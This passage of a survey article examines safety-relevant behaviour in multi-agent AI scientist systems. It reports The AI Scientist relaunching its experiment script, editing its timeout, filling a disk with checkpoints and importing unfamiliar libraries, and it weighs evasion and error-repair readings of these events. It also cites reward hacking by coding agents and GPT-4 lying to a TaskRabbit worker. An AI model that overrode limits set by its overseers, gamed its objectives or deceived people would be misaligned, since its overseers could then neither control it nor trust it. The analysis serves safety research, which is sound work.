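# Safety-relevant behavior in multi-agent AI scientist systems, 2024–2026

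## How AI scientist systems are built

An AI scientist system is a set of language-model agents, or separate calls to a language model, that together carry out several stages of research, from the first idea to the written result. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) traces the ambition to automate research back to DENDRAL and the Automated Mathematician, programs of the 1970s that worked on chemical structures and on mathematics. Language models let a program attempt more of the steps, because one model can draft a hypothesis, write the code to test it and write up the outcome.

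Three of the best-known systems are The AI Scientist, the AI co-scientist and the Virtual Lab. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners, writes and runs machine learning experiments. Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses, mostly in the life sciences. Stanford University's Virtual Lab plans biomedical research through staged meetings between agents.

Much of the debate about the safety of AI scientist systems goes back to 2024, when The AI Scientist relaunched its own experiment script in one run and tried to extend its time limit in another. The conclusions we can draw from those events depend on which program ran the script, where the time limit was set, and what text the model received when the time ran out.

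### The parts, in one small example

A researcher might want to know whether a small neural network trained on the works of Shakespeare learns faster when the learning rate (the size of each correction during training) starts high and then falls. The training code is in a file called experiment.py and finishes within a few minutes. A language model by itself can only answer in text. It becomes part of an **agent** when a programmer puts it in a loop where its output triggers an action, such as an edit to the file, and the result goes back to the model as new text.

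The **harness** is the human-written program that runs this loop. It sends the prompts, saves the file that the agent edits, runs that file and collects its printed output. This file is called the **experiment script**. The harness controls when the script starts and how long it can run.

Suppose the agent's edit makes training fifty times slower. The harness stops the script after a **timeout**, say two hours. This timeout is set outside the script, so editing experiment.py doesn't change it. But if the agent can write to the folder containing the harness's source code, it could change the timeout there.

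A timeout also only limits how long the script runs. During that time, the script can fill the disk, download files or start other programs, some of which may keep running after the harness stops the script. A **sandbox** restricts these actions by running the code in an isolated computing environment that limits memory, storage and network access and hides the rest of the machine from the code.

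Finally, the **trace logs** contain the prompts, the messages, every version of the script, and the commands and their outputs. If the researcher comes back to find a script that trains for half as long as planned, she can't tell from the final file alone whether the agent shortened the training to fit the time limit or as part of the experimental plan. She can find out by reading the message that came just before the edit, which is in the logs.

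A second model call could read the results and criticize them. A multi-agent system has several agents with separate roles or contexts (a context is the text that a model receives in a given call) that exchange messages or work products. A single criticism at the end of the process barely meets this definition. The arrangement fits much better if the critic's comments go back to the first agent, which revises its work and returns it for another round.

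### The AI Scientist of 2024: a chain of model calls

The first version of The AI Scientist starts from a template that people supply. The template contains a small working experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare's works, along with simple plotting code and an empty LaTeX paper. Lu and colleagues wrote templates for three areas: diffusion models (which generate images and other data by removing noise), language models, and learning dynamics.

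The harness first prompts a language model to propose research directions that vary or extend those already in an archive, a method the developers took from evolutionary computation. The prompt casts the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper", according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), a later and fuller description of the system. Each entry has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, the model then queries Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds, and the system drops any idea too close to published work.

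The second phase matters most for safety because the system runs code it wrote. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that turns a language model's output into file edits, plans up to five experiments. It edits the experiment script for the first one, and the harness runs the script, with a two-hour timeout for each experiment. If the script crashes or exceeds the timeout, the harness passes the error message to Aider, which patches the code for another try, up to four times. In both cases, the implied request to the model is to fix the code so that the run completes.

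After a successful run, Aider writes notes in the style of a lab journal, revises the plan and starts the next experiment. The execution history stays in its context throughout. Aider can change the script in any way, not just adjust preset settings. Lu and colleagues observed in 2024 that this freedom "occasionally leads to unexpected outcomes".

Next, Aider writes the paper section by section, from the introduction to the conclusion, with instructions to use only real results from the notes and figures. The system then searches Semantic Scholar for related work for up to 20 rounds, removes repetition from the draft and compiles the document. It sends any typesetting errors back to Aider to fix.

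The last stage is an automated reviewer, which in 2024 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It takes the text of the finished paper and scores it under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the best configuration, the system generates five reviews, then calls the model once more in the role of an area chair (the person who weighs the referees' reports at a conference) to merge them into one verdict. The system can add the scores to its archive and use them to guide later ideas. The reviewer runs only after the experiments have ended and does not receive the commands that produced the paper.

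The 2024 version is only loosely a multi-agent system. The harness assigns the roles of idea generator, coder, writer and reviewer to model calls in a fixed order, and work moves almost entirely in one direction. No second agent inspects an edit before the script runs, and none can object to it. The system's runs are therefore evidence about how a coding agent behaves in a repair loop, but provide little evidence about how agents behave toward one another.

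The low cost of the chain also affects how closely people monitor it. Lu and colleagues estimate that each paper costs less than $15 to produce and that the system could produce hundreds a week. At that volume, people can read the trace logs of only a small share of runs unless someone is assigned to read them.

### The template-free version: a search tree in four stages

The later version, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, does not use the human-written starting code and divides the work among several models. OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and criticizes code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o examines the plots, and o4-mini runs the automated reviewer.

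Ideas now begin as short proposals that resemble the abstract of a paper, and literature searches feed into them as they form. A component called the experiment progress manager then takes the chosen idea through four stages:

1. A preliminary investigation, which ends once a basic prototype runs.
2. Tuning of the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), which ends when training has stabilized and the code has run on at least two datasets.
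3. The main research agenda, which ends when the compute budget for the stage runs out.
4. Ablation studies, in which the system removes or changes one component at a time to measure its contribution. This stage, too, ends with its budget.

Within each stage, the system searches a tree in which each node is one attempt, consisting of a plan, a script, its results, its plots and any error. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan and the script, and a Python interpreter immediately runs the script for up to an hour. If the script fails, the system records the error, marks the node as buggy and ends that attempt. If it succeeds, the system draws plots and passes them to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o finds a flaw in the plots, even a missing legend or a misleading axis, the system also marks the node as buggy.

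The system then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it tries to repair a buggy node in a new child node. Otherwise it tries to improve a working node, and GPT-4o ranks the candidates by their metrics, training behavior and plots. Special nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds to compute averages and spreads. At the end of a stage, a model-based evaluator compares the leaf nodes and selects one as the root of the next stage. The process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

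The new design makes three changes that matter for safety. Errors no longer go straight back to a coder with a long running history; they stay in a node's record until the search returns to them, which may never happen. Many scripts run at the same time, so a script that uses too many resources can affect the others unless a sandbox separates them. The system also writes its own code to fetch datasets from the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository, so a sandbox that blocked all network access would break this feature.

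The template-free version is closer to a multi-agent system than its predecessor. It uses models from different companies in different roles, and its critics' findings affect what happens next. It is still not a group of agents in conversation, because parallel nodes do not send each other messages. A child node inherits its parent's code and error record, and the progress manager advances the work.

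People are more involved in the system built by Lu and colleagues than the word "automated" might imply. To test it in real peer review, the team sent three generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with the organizers' consent. The team did not edit the papers, but it filtered the system's outputs by hand at every stage, keeping work that fit the workshop's topic, was correctly formatted, and had code that implemented the idea and ran without errors. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The developers argue that without filtering, the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a greater total cost. This is a fair reply to doubts about who wrote the papers, but the filter is still a human checkpoint, and it removes failed runs from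 what outsiders get to read.

### Google's AI co-scientist: a tournament of hypotheses

Google first described its AI co-scientist, built on Gemini 2.0, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in May 2026 under the name Co-Scientist. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and the system returns ranked hypotheses and a research proposal. It has no equivalent of the experiment script.

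A supervisor agent breaks the goal into steps, allocates computing resources and manages a queue of tasks for six kinds of specialist agent, many of which run at the same time. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) groups the six under generating, debating and evolving ideas:

- The generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses.
- The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are and clusters them, so that the pool does not fill with near-copies.
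- The reflection agent works as a peer reviewer and checks each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
- The ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs.
- The evolution agent refines and combines the hypotheses at the top of the ranking.
- The meta-review agent looks for patterns across the reviews and debates, returns them to the system as feedback, and writes the final proposal.

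The product description in Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* differs in two details. In it, the reflection agent also checks safety, and the proximity agent arranges the tournament's matches as well as removing duplicates.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was an upset. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated competitor will win; a 400-point gap means about ten wins for every loss.

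In the co-scientist, Gemini agents decide matches between hypotheses by comparing them or simulating a scientific debate. A high rating therefore means that these agents tend to favor a hypothesis, and laboratory experiments are still needed to test whether it is true. Google tries to ground the agents' judgments in outside facts, and says that most of the system's computation goes into checking claims against literature and data. The agents can search the web and query databases such as ChEMBL, for drug-like molecules, and UniProt, for proteins. In selected collaborations they can also use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

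Of the three systems, this one is the most fully multi-agent in its engineering. Its agents have separate tasks, run in parallel and repeatedly act on one another's output. For example, a critique from the reflection agent can change what the evolution agent writes, and the new version enters the tournament again. However, all the agents run on Gemini, so they share the same training despite their separate roles. The model may therefore tend to miss the same errors when reviewing a hypothesis that it tends to make when drafting one.

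A scientist sets the goal for Co-Scientist, and scientists decide which of its proposals deserve an experiment and then carry it out. According to Nature Asia (2026), the Co-Scientist team and the team behind Robin, a multi-agent research system published in *Nature* on the same day, both present their systems as collaborators for researchers, with a scientist always in the loop. Co-Scientist's design requires this, because nothing happens to a proposal unless a scientist acts on it.

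### The Virtual Lab: meetings with a critic in the room

The Virtual Lab is modeled on a university research group. A principal investigator agent, acting as the head of the lab, sets the agenda and synthesizes the discussion. Specialist agents contribute expertise from their fields. In the best-known project, they included an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine learning specialist. A scientific critic agent looks for errors and weak assumptions in the other agents' work.

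The agents work in team meetings and individual meetings. In a team meeting, all the agents discuss a broad question, such as which approach to take. The principal investigator opens, the specialists and the critic respond, and the principal investigator then sums up and decides the next step. In an individual meeting, one agent handles a specific task, such as writing a piece of code, and the critic can also take part. The agents communicate only in text in these meetings, so a transcript records the whole exchange.

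The Stanford researchers used the system to design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against recent variants of SARS-CoV-2. According to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the project, they chose this target because variants can evade antibodies faster than new treatments are usually developed. JN.1 and KP.3, for example, evade several existing antibodies because of mutations in the part of the spike protein that attaches to human cells.

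The agents' first major decision was to modify known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from scratch. A computational pipeline then generated candidate sequences, modeled how each would fit against the viral protein, and estimated how strongly it would bind. The review article *The impact of artificial intelligence on biomarker discovery* describes the agents as orchestrating all of these steps. People then tested candidates in the laboratory and found some that bound to emerging variants. They also gave high-level guidance along the way, but wrote only about 1% of the project's text.

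In the Virtual Lab, agents with distinct roles respond to one another over several rounds, and a critic comments before the group commits to a plan. The critic can therefore stop a bad idea before much work has gone into it, provided it recognizes the idea as bad. In The AI Scientist (2024), the review takes place after the experiments are finished.

### Powers and points of human entry

The word "scientist" in these systems' names hides large differences in what each can do without help.

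| System | Text it writes | Code | Wet lab | Who executes its proposals | Where people enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template-based (2024) | Ideas, plans, papers, reviews | Edits a script, which the harness runs | None | The system | They supply the template before the run and can read the paper and logs after it |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | Ideas, plans, papers, reviews | Writes scripts from scratch and runs several at once | None | The system | They set the topic and can add datasets; for the workshop test they filtered outputs at every stage |
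| Google's AI co-scientist | Hypotheses, critiques, research proposals | Calls search, databases and sometimes AlphaFold; has no experiment script | None | Scientists outside the system | They set the goal, choose among the proposals and do the experiments |
| Virtual Lab | Agendas, discussion, critiques, designs | Writes and orchestrates a computational design pipeline | Only through people | The agents' pipeline for the computation, people for the laboratory work | They give high-level guidance and do all the laboratory work |

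No agent in Google's co-scientist edits a script that a harness then runs under a timeout, so none could have extended a timeout, regardless of how Gemini tends to behave. The supervisor agent does divide computing resources among the other agents, but that is its assigned job. Nobody has reported a timeout edit by the co-scientist, but this is no evidence that its agents respect limits better than those of The AI Scientist.

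The AI Scientist works only on computational experiments, and a poor idea in its archive wastes some computing time. A hypothesis from the co-scientist may concern a pathogen or a toxin, and any harm would come after a person acted on it. Timeouts and sandboxes around the model can't prevent that harm, which is why Google tested the system for chemical and biological misuse. The Virtual Lab falls between the two systems. Its agents produce working code, and its designs are made into physical molecules, but only after people agree to make them.

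The two versions of The AI Scientist are hard to compare because they handle time limits differently. One allows two hours for an experiment and sends an overrun back to the same coding assistant for repair. The other allows one hour for a node and may permanently abandon a node that fails. The published papers don't make the comparison easier, because the developers chose the three workshop submissions partly for code that ran without errors, and a run that had trouble with its time limit would have been a poor candidate. A sound comparison would run different models in the same harness, with the same script, time limit and error message. It would count how many runs reached the limit, and in how many of those the agent changed the limit without changing the slow experiment.

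## What The AI Scientist did in its 2024 runs

In August 2024, Lu and colleagues described four unwanted behaviors of The AI Scientist in a short passage on safe code execution. The system relaunched its own experiment script in one run and filled nearly a terabyte of storage in another. It also tried to extend its time limit and imported unfamiliar software libraries. The developers also listed a helpful behavior, in which the system fixed one of their mistakes. Their other accounts of these events add a few details and contradict the first one in places.

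### The relaunched script

In one run, the system added a command to the experiment script that started the same script again. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behavior in machine learning, identifies the command as os.system. This Python function runs a line of text as if someone had typed it into a terminal.

The harness starts the script once. When that copy reaches the new line, it starts a second copy, which reaches the same line and starts a third. A plain os.system call waits for the program it started, so the earlier copies stay open and keep using memory. If the line is above the training code, a new copy could start every few seconds, but if it is below, each copy would have to finish training before starting the next.

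Lu and colleagues report an uncontrolled increase in Python processes that someone eventually had to stop by hand. They don't say how many processes there were or how long the problem lasted. The two-hour timeout evidently didn't solve it, either because someone noticed it sooner or because the harness stopped only the copy it had started.

### The time limit

When experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna and colleagues reproduce one such edit, which changes the timeout from two hours to four. The developers consistently describe these edits as attempts and never report that an experiment ran longer as a result. The dispute over what the edit means is partly about whether it could have let an experiment run longer.

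An ordinary research idea can easily hit a two-hour limit. One of the system's ideas concerned grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples jumps long after the network has fit its training data. It called for models with four depths and four widths, or 16 combinations. The template trains each model on four datasets with three random seeds, so a script that tried every combination in one experiment would run 192 trainings and have 37.5 seconds for each. Splitting the same plan across five experiments would leave about three minutes per training.

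Lu and colleagues print the coding assistant's instructions, which give the number of runs and the exact command the harness will use. The instructions don't include the time limit, so the assistant may have first learned of it when an experiment overran.

The published settings allow five experiments per idea, four attempts at each experiment and 7,200 seconds per attempt. The longest possible runtime for one idea is therefore:

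5 × 4 × 7,200 seconds = 144,000 seconds = 40 hours

Reaching this total would require every experiment to time out three times and then finish just within the limit on its fourth attempt. However, the developers count attempts in two ways. Their 2024 settings list a maximum of four attempts, while the main text of the same paper allows the assistant to "re-attempt up to four times". The settings that Lu and colleagues published in 2026 also list four re-attempts. If the first attempt is not counted among those four, each experiment has five attempts and the total rises to 50 hours. A four-hour limit on every attempt would double either total.

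Actual runs were far shorter. Lu and colleagues report that a batch of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. If each processor worked on one idea at a time, the average idea took a little under two hours, including all its experiments. A single overrun takes two hours, so ideas averaged at most about one overrun each, and probably far fewer, because successful experiments also took time.

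### A checkpoint at every step

In one run, The AI Scientist edited the code to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through training) every time training adjusted the model's weights. The files took up nearly a terabyte. Researchers save checkpoints now and then so they can resume an interrupted run or study how the model changed.

Some of the system's ideas gave it a reason to save checkpoints. One idea about grokking involved saving copies of the model at several key points in training. Saving a checkpoint at every step goes much further than that, and the developers don't say which idea led to it.

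This calculation is illustrative and does not reconstruct the incident. The storage needed is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), times the bytes stored for each parameter, times the number of saves. The 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues includes the code of a template for small diffusion models, and the template's network has 296,450 parameters. Suppose each save holds the weights, the two extra values per weight that the training algorithm keeps, and the template's running average of the weights. That is four values per parameter, or 16 bytes at four bytes per value.

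| Quantity | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 296,450 × 16 bytes | 4.74 megabytes |
| One experiment | 4.74 megabytes × 10,000 steps × 4 datasets | 190 gigabytes |
| Five experiments | 190 gigabytes × 5 | 949 gigabytes |

A model of this size is tiny by current standards, and a single checkpoint is about as large as a photograph. Checkpoints of a model with ten million parameters would fill a terabyte much sooner. Each would take 120 megabytes even without the running average, so about 8,300 would be enough.

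The timeout offers little protection against an experiment filling the disk. Writing a terabyte in two hours requires about 139 megabytes per second, which an ordinary solid-state drive can manage.

### Unfamiliar libraries and a missing folder

Lu and colleagues give the least detail about the libraries. They write that the system occasionally imported unfamiliar ones, which added to their safety concerns. A library is a package of code that other people wrote, and importing it runs that code with the same permissions as the script. Lu and colleagues don't name the libraries or say whether the system installed any that were not already on the machine. Their description could fit an obscure plotting package or a malicious one, so it is hard to tell how serious this was.

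In the helpful case, the developers had forgotten to create the folder where the grokking template's script was supposed to save its results. They report that The AI Scientist caught this error when it occurred and fixed it in every successful run that produced a paper.

That perfect record is weak evidence of reliability, because a run that failed to fix the folder would probably have crashed and produced no paper. Four language models generated 204 ideas with this template, and 104 of the ideas became completed papers. The developers don't say how many of the other 100 failed because of the missing folder.

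Lu and colleagues present the repair as a benefit of the lack of guardrails. But the repair only required permission to edit the experiment script and create a folder in the system's working directory. A sandbox could allow both and still limit storage and the number of processes. The repair does show that the freedom to edit code in response to an error, which allowed the timeout edits, also made the system useful.

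### How the accounts differ

Sakana AI's launch post for the system presented two of the behaviors under the heading "Bloopers". The 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues repeats the descriptions of all four almost word for word. Later that year, Dharna and colleagues retold two of them, with a new statement from the system's developers. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote the original paper and both 2026 papers, so these are not independent reports.

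| | Lu and colleagues, 2024 | Sakana AI, launch post | Lu and colleagues, 2026 | Dharna and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaunched script | Processes multiplied until someone intervened | Script called itself endlessly | Processes multiplied | Script called itself endlessly and crashed |
| Time limit | Attempts "in some cases" | One case | Attempts "sometimes" | One case, from two hours to four |
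| Checkpoints | Nearly a terabyte | Not mentioned | Nearly a terabyte | Not mentioned |
| Unfamiliar libraries | Occasional | Not mentioned | Occasional | Not mentioned |
| Containment | "Minimal direct sandboxing" | Sandboxing suggested as a remedy | "Minimal direct sandboxing" | "Controlled sandbox" |

The accounts of how the relaunch ended are compatible, because a person may have stepped in after a crash. The number of timeout edits is less clear. The two papers by Lu and colleagues imply several, while the launch post and the retelling describe only one.

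The most important disagreement between the accounts is about the sandbox. In the retelling, the developers say that they let the system run code "within a controlled sandbox", in a section titled "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints". A reader could conclude that the system escaped from an isolated environment, but none of the accounts describes this. The 2024 description is more credible because the developers wrote it soon after the runs and it fits what happened. A sandbox with limits on storage and processes would have stopped both the terabyte of files and the endless copies. The developers did impose a time limit and a fixed choice of datasets, and may have had these in mind when they later used the word "sandbox".

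The 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues contains a similar tension. It says that code generated by the template-free version could interact with the operating system only through controlled file access in a separate folder for each run, but its safety discussion says that The AI Scientist has minimal direct sandboxing. The Python module that the paper names for starting experiments doesn't confine a program to a folder, and the description mentions nothing else that would.

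In the launch post, Sakana AI wrote that the system had been "modifying and launching its own execution script", a phrase that is easy to misread. The script was the experiment script, which the system was supposed to modify. Only launching it was outside the system's role, because the harness was meant to do that.

The post also says that the system tried to modify "its own code" to extend the timeout. A headline in Ars Technica, a technology news site, similarly said that a research model had unexpectedly modified its own code to extend its runtime. The system's task was to change the code for its experiments, although the phrase "its own code" suggests a program that rewrites itself. Lu and colleagues list research on the system's own code as a possible future direction, so it was not part of the 2024 experiments.

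### The missing count

The developers don't say how often any of this happened. They do report how many ideas reached each stage, for each template and each of the four language models they tested: Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B. Added up across the models, the figures from Lu and colleagues are:

| Template | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments passed | Papers completed |
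|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 204 | 163 | 108 | 106 |
| Language modeling | 208 | 172 | 94 | 80 |
| Grokking | 204 | 180 | 115 | 104 |
| Total | 616 | 515 | 317 | 290 |

The useful figure is the share of overruns that led the system to edit the time limit. Dividing the known incidents by all 616 ideas is less informative, because some ideas never reached the experiment stage and many others probably never ran into the limit. If there were five such edits, for example, they would amount to less than 1% of all ideas, but if only ten experiments had overrun, the system would have edited the limit half the time. The published numbers are compatible with either a rare glitch or a habit.

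The incidents could also have come mainly from one of the four models, since the developers don't say which model was running in each case. They also don't say whether the incidents happened during the runs in the table or during earlier development.

A full disk or a machine clogged with processes was much easier to notice than a changed time limit or an odd import, which is visible only to someone who reads the code. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts are "easy to spot and patch" at current levels of capability. That may be true of the attempts they found, but they describe no systematic search of the runs for others.

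The template-free version doesn't provide the missing evidence. Lu and colleagues' 2026 discussion of safe code execution repeats the earlier incidents without adding new ones or saying which version produced them. Because the template-free version can abandon a failed attempt, the model also has fewer occasions to respond to a timeout, so a lack of reported timeout edits would not show that the newer models behave better.

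A reader could answer some of these questions from the logs. Lu and colleagues link to a public repository with the papers, run files and logs from their experiments. But neither they nor Sakana AI say which runs produced the published examples of edited code, so a reader would first have to find those runs, if the repository contains them. The examples show what the system changed, and the full logs would also show the error message it had just received and what it wrote before making the change.

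## Two readings of the timeout edit: evading a limit or fixing an error

Sakana AI's launch post included images of two of the edits, each with a few lines of explanation from the model. For the timeout edit, the model wrote that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed to "increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts" in experiment.py. It described the relaunch edit as a way to start the next experiment automatically once the current one finished.

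People have drawn opposite conclusions from these lines. Some see an agent removing a limit it ran into, as AI safety researchers had long warned agents would. Others see a coding tool responding to an error message as it would to any other. Both groups accept most of the same facts, but they disagree about why the model made the edit, and therefore about what a more capable model would do in the same situation.

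### The evasion reading: a limit is one more obstacle

Lu and colleagues, who developed the system, called the edits creative but added that "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints" could matter for AI safety. The system could have made its experiments faster instead of editing the timeout, and this is the hardest part of the episode to dismiss.

An agent studying grokking and an agent studying image generation have different goals, but both would get further with more time, more storage and fewer restrictions. AI safety researchers use the term **instrumental convergence** for the claim that agents will tend to seek the same means to many different goals. Some commentators saw it in The AI Scientist's behavior, because the incidents involved more running time, disk space and processes. They welcomed the episode as a harmless, small-scale example of a problem that could become serious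 in stronger systems.

The argument also works for a system that has no wishes. Suppose a program picks whichever edit seems most likely to make a failed run succeed. Shortening the training takes some thought and may spoil the experiment, while changing the one number that sets the timeout is easy. Whether or not it intends to evade the limit, the program will often change the number unless something in its training or instructions discourages it.

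Dharna and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for this view. They distinguish systems that exploit a badly chosen objective from systems that pursue a reasonable objective by exploiting gaps in their surroundings. One example of the first kind is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points, and repeatedly circled a lagoon to hit the same three targets instead of finishing the race. The timeout edit looks more like the second kind, because completing the experiment was a reasonable objective and the problem was what the system could change while pursuing it.

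Several of their examples have this form. Agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft II found that if they left the area where they had control, the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. An evolutionary algorithm set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. A program controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor kept it stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. No engineer would have used the coils that way, but the program had no information about the strain and no rule against using them.

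People often leave such constraints unstated because other people respect them anyway. Dharna and colleagues argue that an AI agent has to respect only the constraints its designers build in. They conclude that a sufficiently capable optimizer treats guardrails "not as rules but as just another part of the environment".

Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text and other data, gave some hope that this would change, since they have picked up much human common sense. Dharna and colleagues think the models have made the problem worse. In one of their examples, researchers trained an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack, using a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. The agent seemed to succeed at the difficult task of finding a character called the Oracle in 40% of attempts. It had actually learned to kill and eat a yellow mold on the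 first level, which makes the player hallucinate. Monsters then kept changing their appearance until one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had never found this trick, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance helped the agent reach rarer parts of the game.

Coding agents still behaved in similar ways in late 2025. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that uses programming tasks to test for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. It reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behavior by both of them and Google's Gemini CLI.

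However, many of the examples that Dharna and colleagues collected come from systems that learned by trial and error, with rewards for success, over a very large number of attempts. The AI Scientist's language models did not change during its runs, and each experiment got four or five attempts at most. Any learned tendency to remove time limits must therefore have come from the models' earlier training. Dharna and colleagues point out that developers use reinforcement learning to teach foundation models skills such as coding, and a model rewarded for code that runs could learn to remove whatever stops the code. The published record doesn't show that any of the four models from 2024 had learned to do this.

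Another of their examples shows why it helps to check the details before drawing conclusions. In a safety test, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a visual puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The model chose to lie, but the researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and typed in the messages. Press reports nonetheless described the model as having spontaneously hired a human.

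### The repair reading: the model fixed the error it received

Readers who compared Sakana AI's images with the code it released found a more ordinary explanation for the timeout edit. It depends on the difference between two files:

| | experiment.py | perform_experiments.py |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Experiment script | Harness |
| Who edits it | The model, through Aider | The human developers |
| Timing code in the released version | Uses a variable called og_t0 to time the run, but sets no limit | Stops a run that takes too long |

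The edit in the image changes a check in experiment.py that compares the current time with og_t0. The released harness doesn't measure time this way, but the timing code in the released templates for experiment.py uses the same variable. The limit therefore seems to have been part of the experiment script, alongside settings the model was free to change, such as the learning rate. As far as the released code shows, Aider had no access to the harness file.

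This also affects whether the edit could have worked. If both the script and the harness have a time limit, the lower one decides how long a run can last:

longest run = min(script's limit, harness's limit)

If both limits are 7,200 seconds, raising the script's limit to 14,400 has no effect, because the harness still stops the run at 7,200. But the image appears to come from an earlier version of the system that handled timeouts differently. If the script's limit was the only one at the time, the edit would have doubled the time available.

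The released prompts and code comments don't forbid changing the timeout or explain that a separate program runs the script and enforces its own limits. With only this information, a model could easily take the timeout for one more adjustable number in the file.

The relaunch may have an even simpler cause, a misreading of the prompt. The released prompt contains the words "After you complete each change, we will run the command", followed by the command that starts experiment.py. The developers meant that the harness would run it. The next instruction, in capital letters, is "YOUR PROPOSED CHANGE MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". They meant that the edited script had to work with the command, but a literal reader could conclude that the edit itself should run it. The model's stated aim of starting the next experiment automatically fits this misreading. The relaunch started new copies of a small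 training script, which was separate from the language model that wrote the edit, though some commentators described this as the AI making copies of itself.

Jimmy Koppel, whom Scott Alexander quotes in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), explains the timeout edit by the way Aider works. Aider shows a language model an error and prompts it for a fix. Koppel argues that if the error is a timeout, we should expect the model to respond, "Certainly, I'll remove the timeout". The system that Lu and colleagues describe did send timeouts back to Aider in the same way as crashes. The right fix for a crash is often to change whatever the error message points to, and a model that responds to a timeout message in the same way will change the timeout.

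The terabyte of checkpoints is the weakest example of instrumental convergence and looks like careless programming. According to that theory, agents seek resources because they help them reach their goals. Saving the model after every training step used up disk space without making the experiment more likely to succeed, and a full disk could have made it fail.

Commentators have also compared the model to a junior engineer who responds to a failing test by raising its time limit or changing what it checks. Such an engineer usually isn't trying to deceive anyone. She thinks her job is to make the test pass, when the test is meant to show whether the code works.

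This account also has gaps. The images match none of the experiment logs released with the code, so outsiders can't see the exact prompt, the script before the edit or the earlier edits. The released templates contain og_t0 but no time limit based on it. An earlier template may have had one, perhaps with a comment that warned against changing it. Or the model may have been relaxing a limit it had written itself in a previous attempt, since one of its own proposals was a mechanism to handle timeouts.

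The account is also based on a single image of a timeout edit, and any other such edits may have looked different. Even if all of them have an innocent explanation, we still wouldn't know what the model would have done if the prompt had contained a clear rule.

### Where the two readings disagree

The disagreement is partly about whether the time limit was a rule. Lu and colleagues clearly considered it one, since they wrote of "our imposed time limits". But developers can intend a rule without putting it in the prompt or in code that the model can't change. The released files indicate that the model had permission to edit the script and no instruction to leave the limit alone, so although the edit went against what the developers wanted, the model doesn't seem to have disobeyed them.

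A second issue is whether the model could have inferred the rule. The limit was available to it by the time it made the edit, since its explanation mentions the 7,200 seconds, and a round figure like two hours suggests that a person chose it. But neither fact shows who is allowed to change the limit. A researcher working alone on her own computer would readily raise the time limit for a slow job, but on a shared machine she would ask the administrator first. The released prompts don't indicate which of these situations the model was in. Inferring this is also a lot to expect of a system that, as Lu and colleagues report, struggled even to compare the size of two numbers.

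The model proposed the change openly. This is only weak evidence that it didn't know it was breaking a rule, because a system can knowingly break a rule without hiding it.

An experiment that runs for four hours uses four hours of computing time whether the model misunderstood the limit or ignored it. Similarly, the fusion reactor's coils were under strain regardless of what information the control program had.

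The right remedy depends on why the model made the edit. If it lacked information, one more sentence in the prompt might prevent most such edits. If it treats limits as obstacles, that sentence would prevent far fewer, and the developers would have to put the limit where the model can't change it. The fusion researchers did this when they removed the coils from the program's control and retrained it. A developer who doesn't know which reading is correct can state the rule and also enforce it from outside, which takes little effort.

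The two readings also lead to different predictions about more capable models. If the edit came from a misunderstanding, better models should cause fewer incidents, because they should be better at recognizing what people want. If it came from a tendency to get past obstacles, better models may cause more incidents, because they will find more ways to get past them. The NetHack agent's behavior supports the second prediction.

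However, Dharna and colleagues also include a case that partly supports the first. An agent learning to play Minecraft found a glitch that put an item in its inventory without crafting, and collected the reward for crafting it. That agent had started from a general model of human play. When the researchers started instead from a model that had concentrated on the first few minutes of the game, where people craft basic items properly, the agent did not exploit the glitch. The researchers thought it had a stronger grasp of the correct way to do the task. Greater ability can therefore lead to more exploits or fewer, depending on whether it consists of better search or better knowledge of how people do the task.

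### Do the standards for alarm keep moving?

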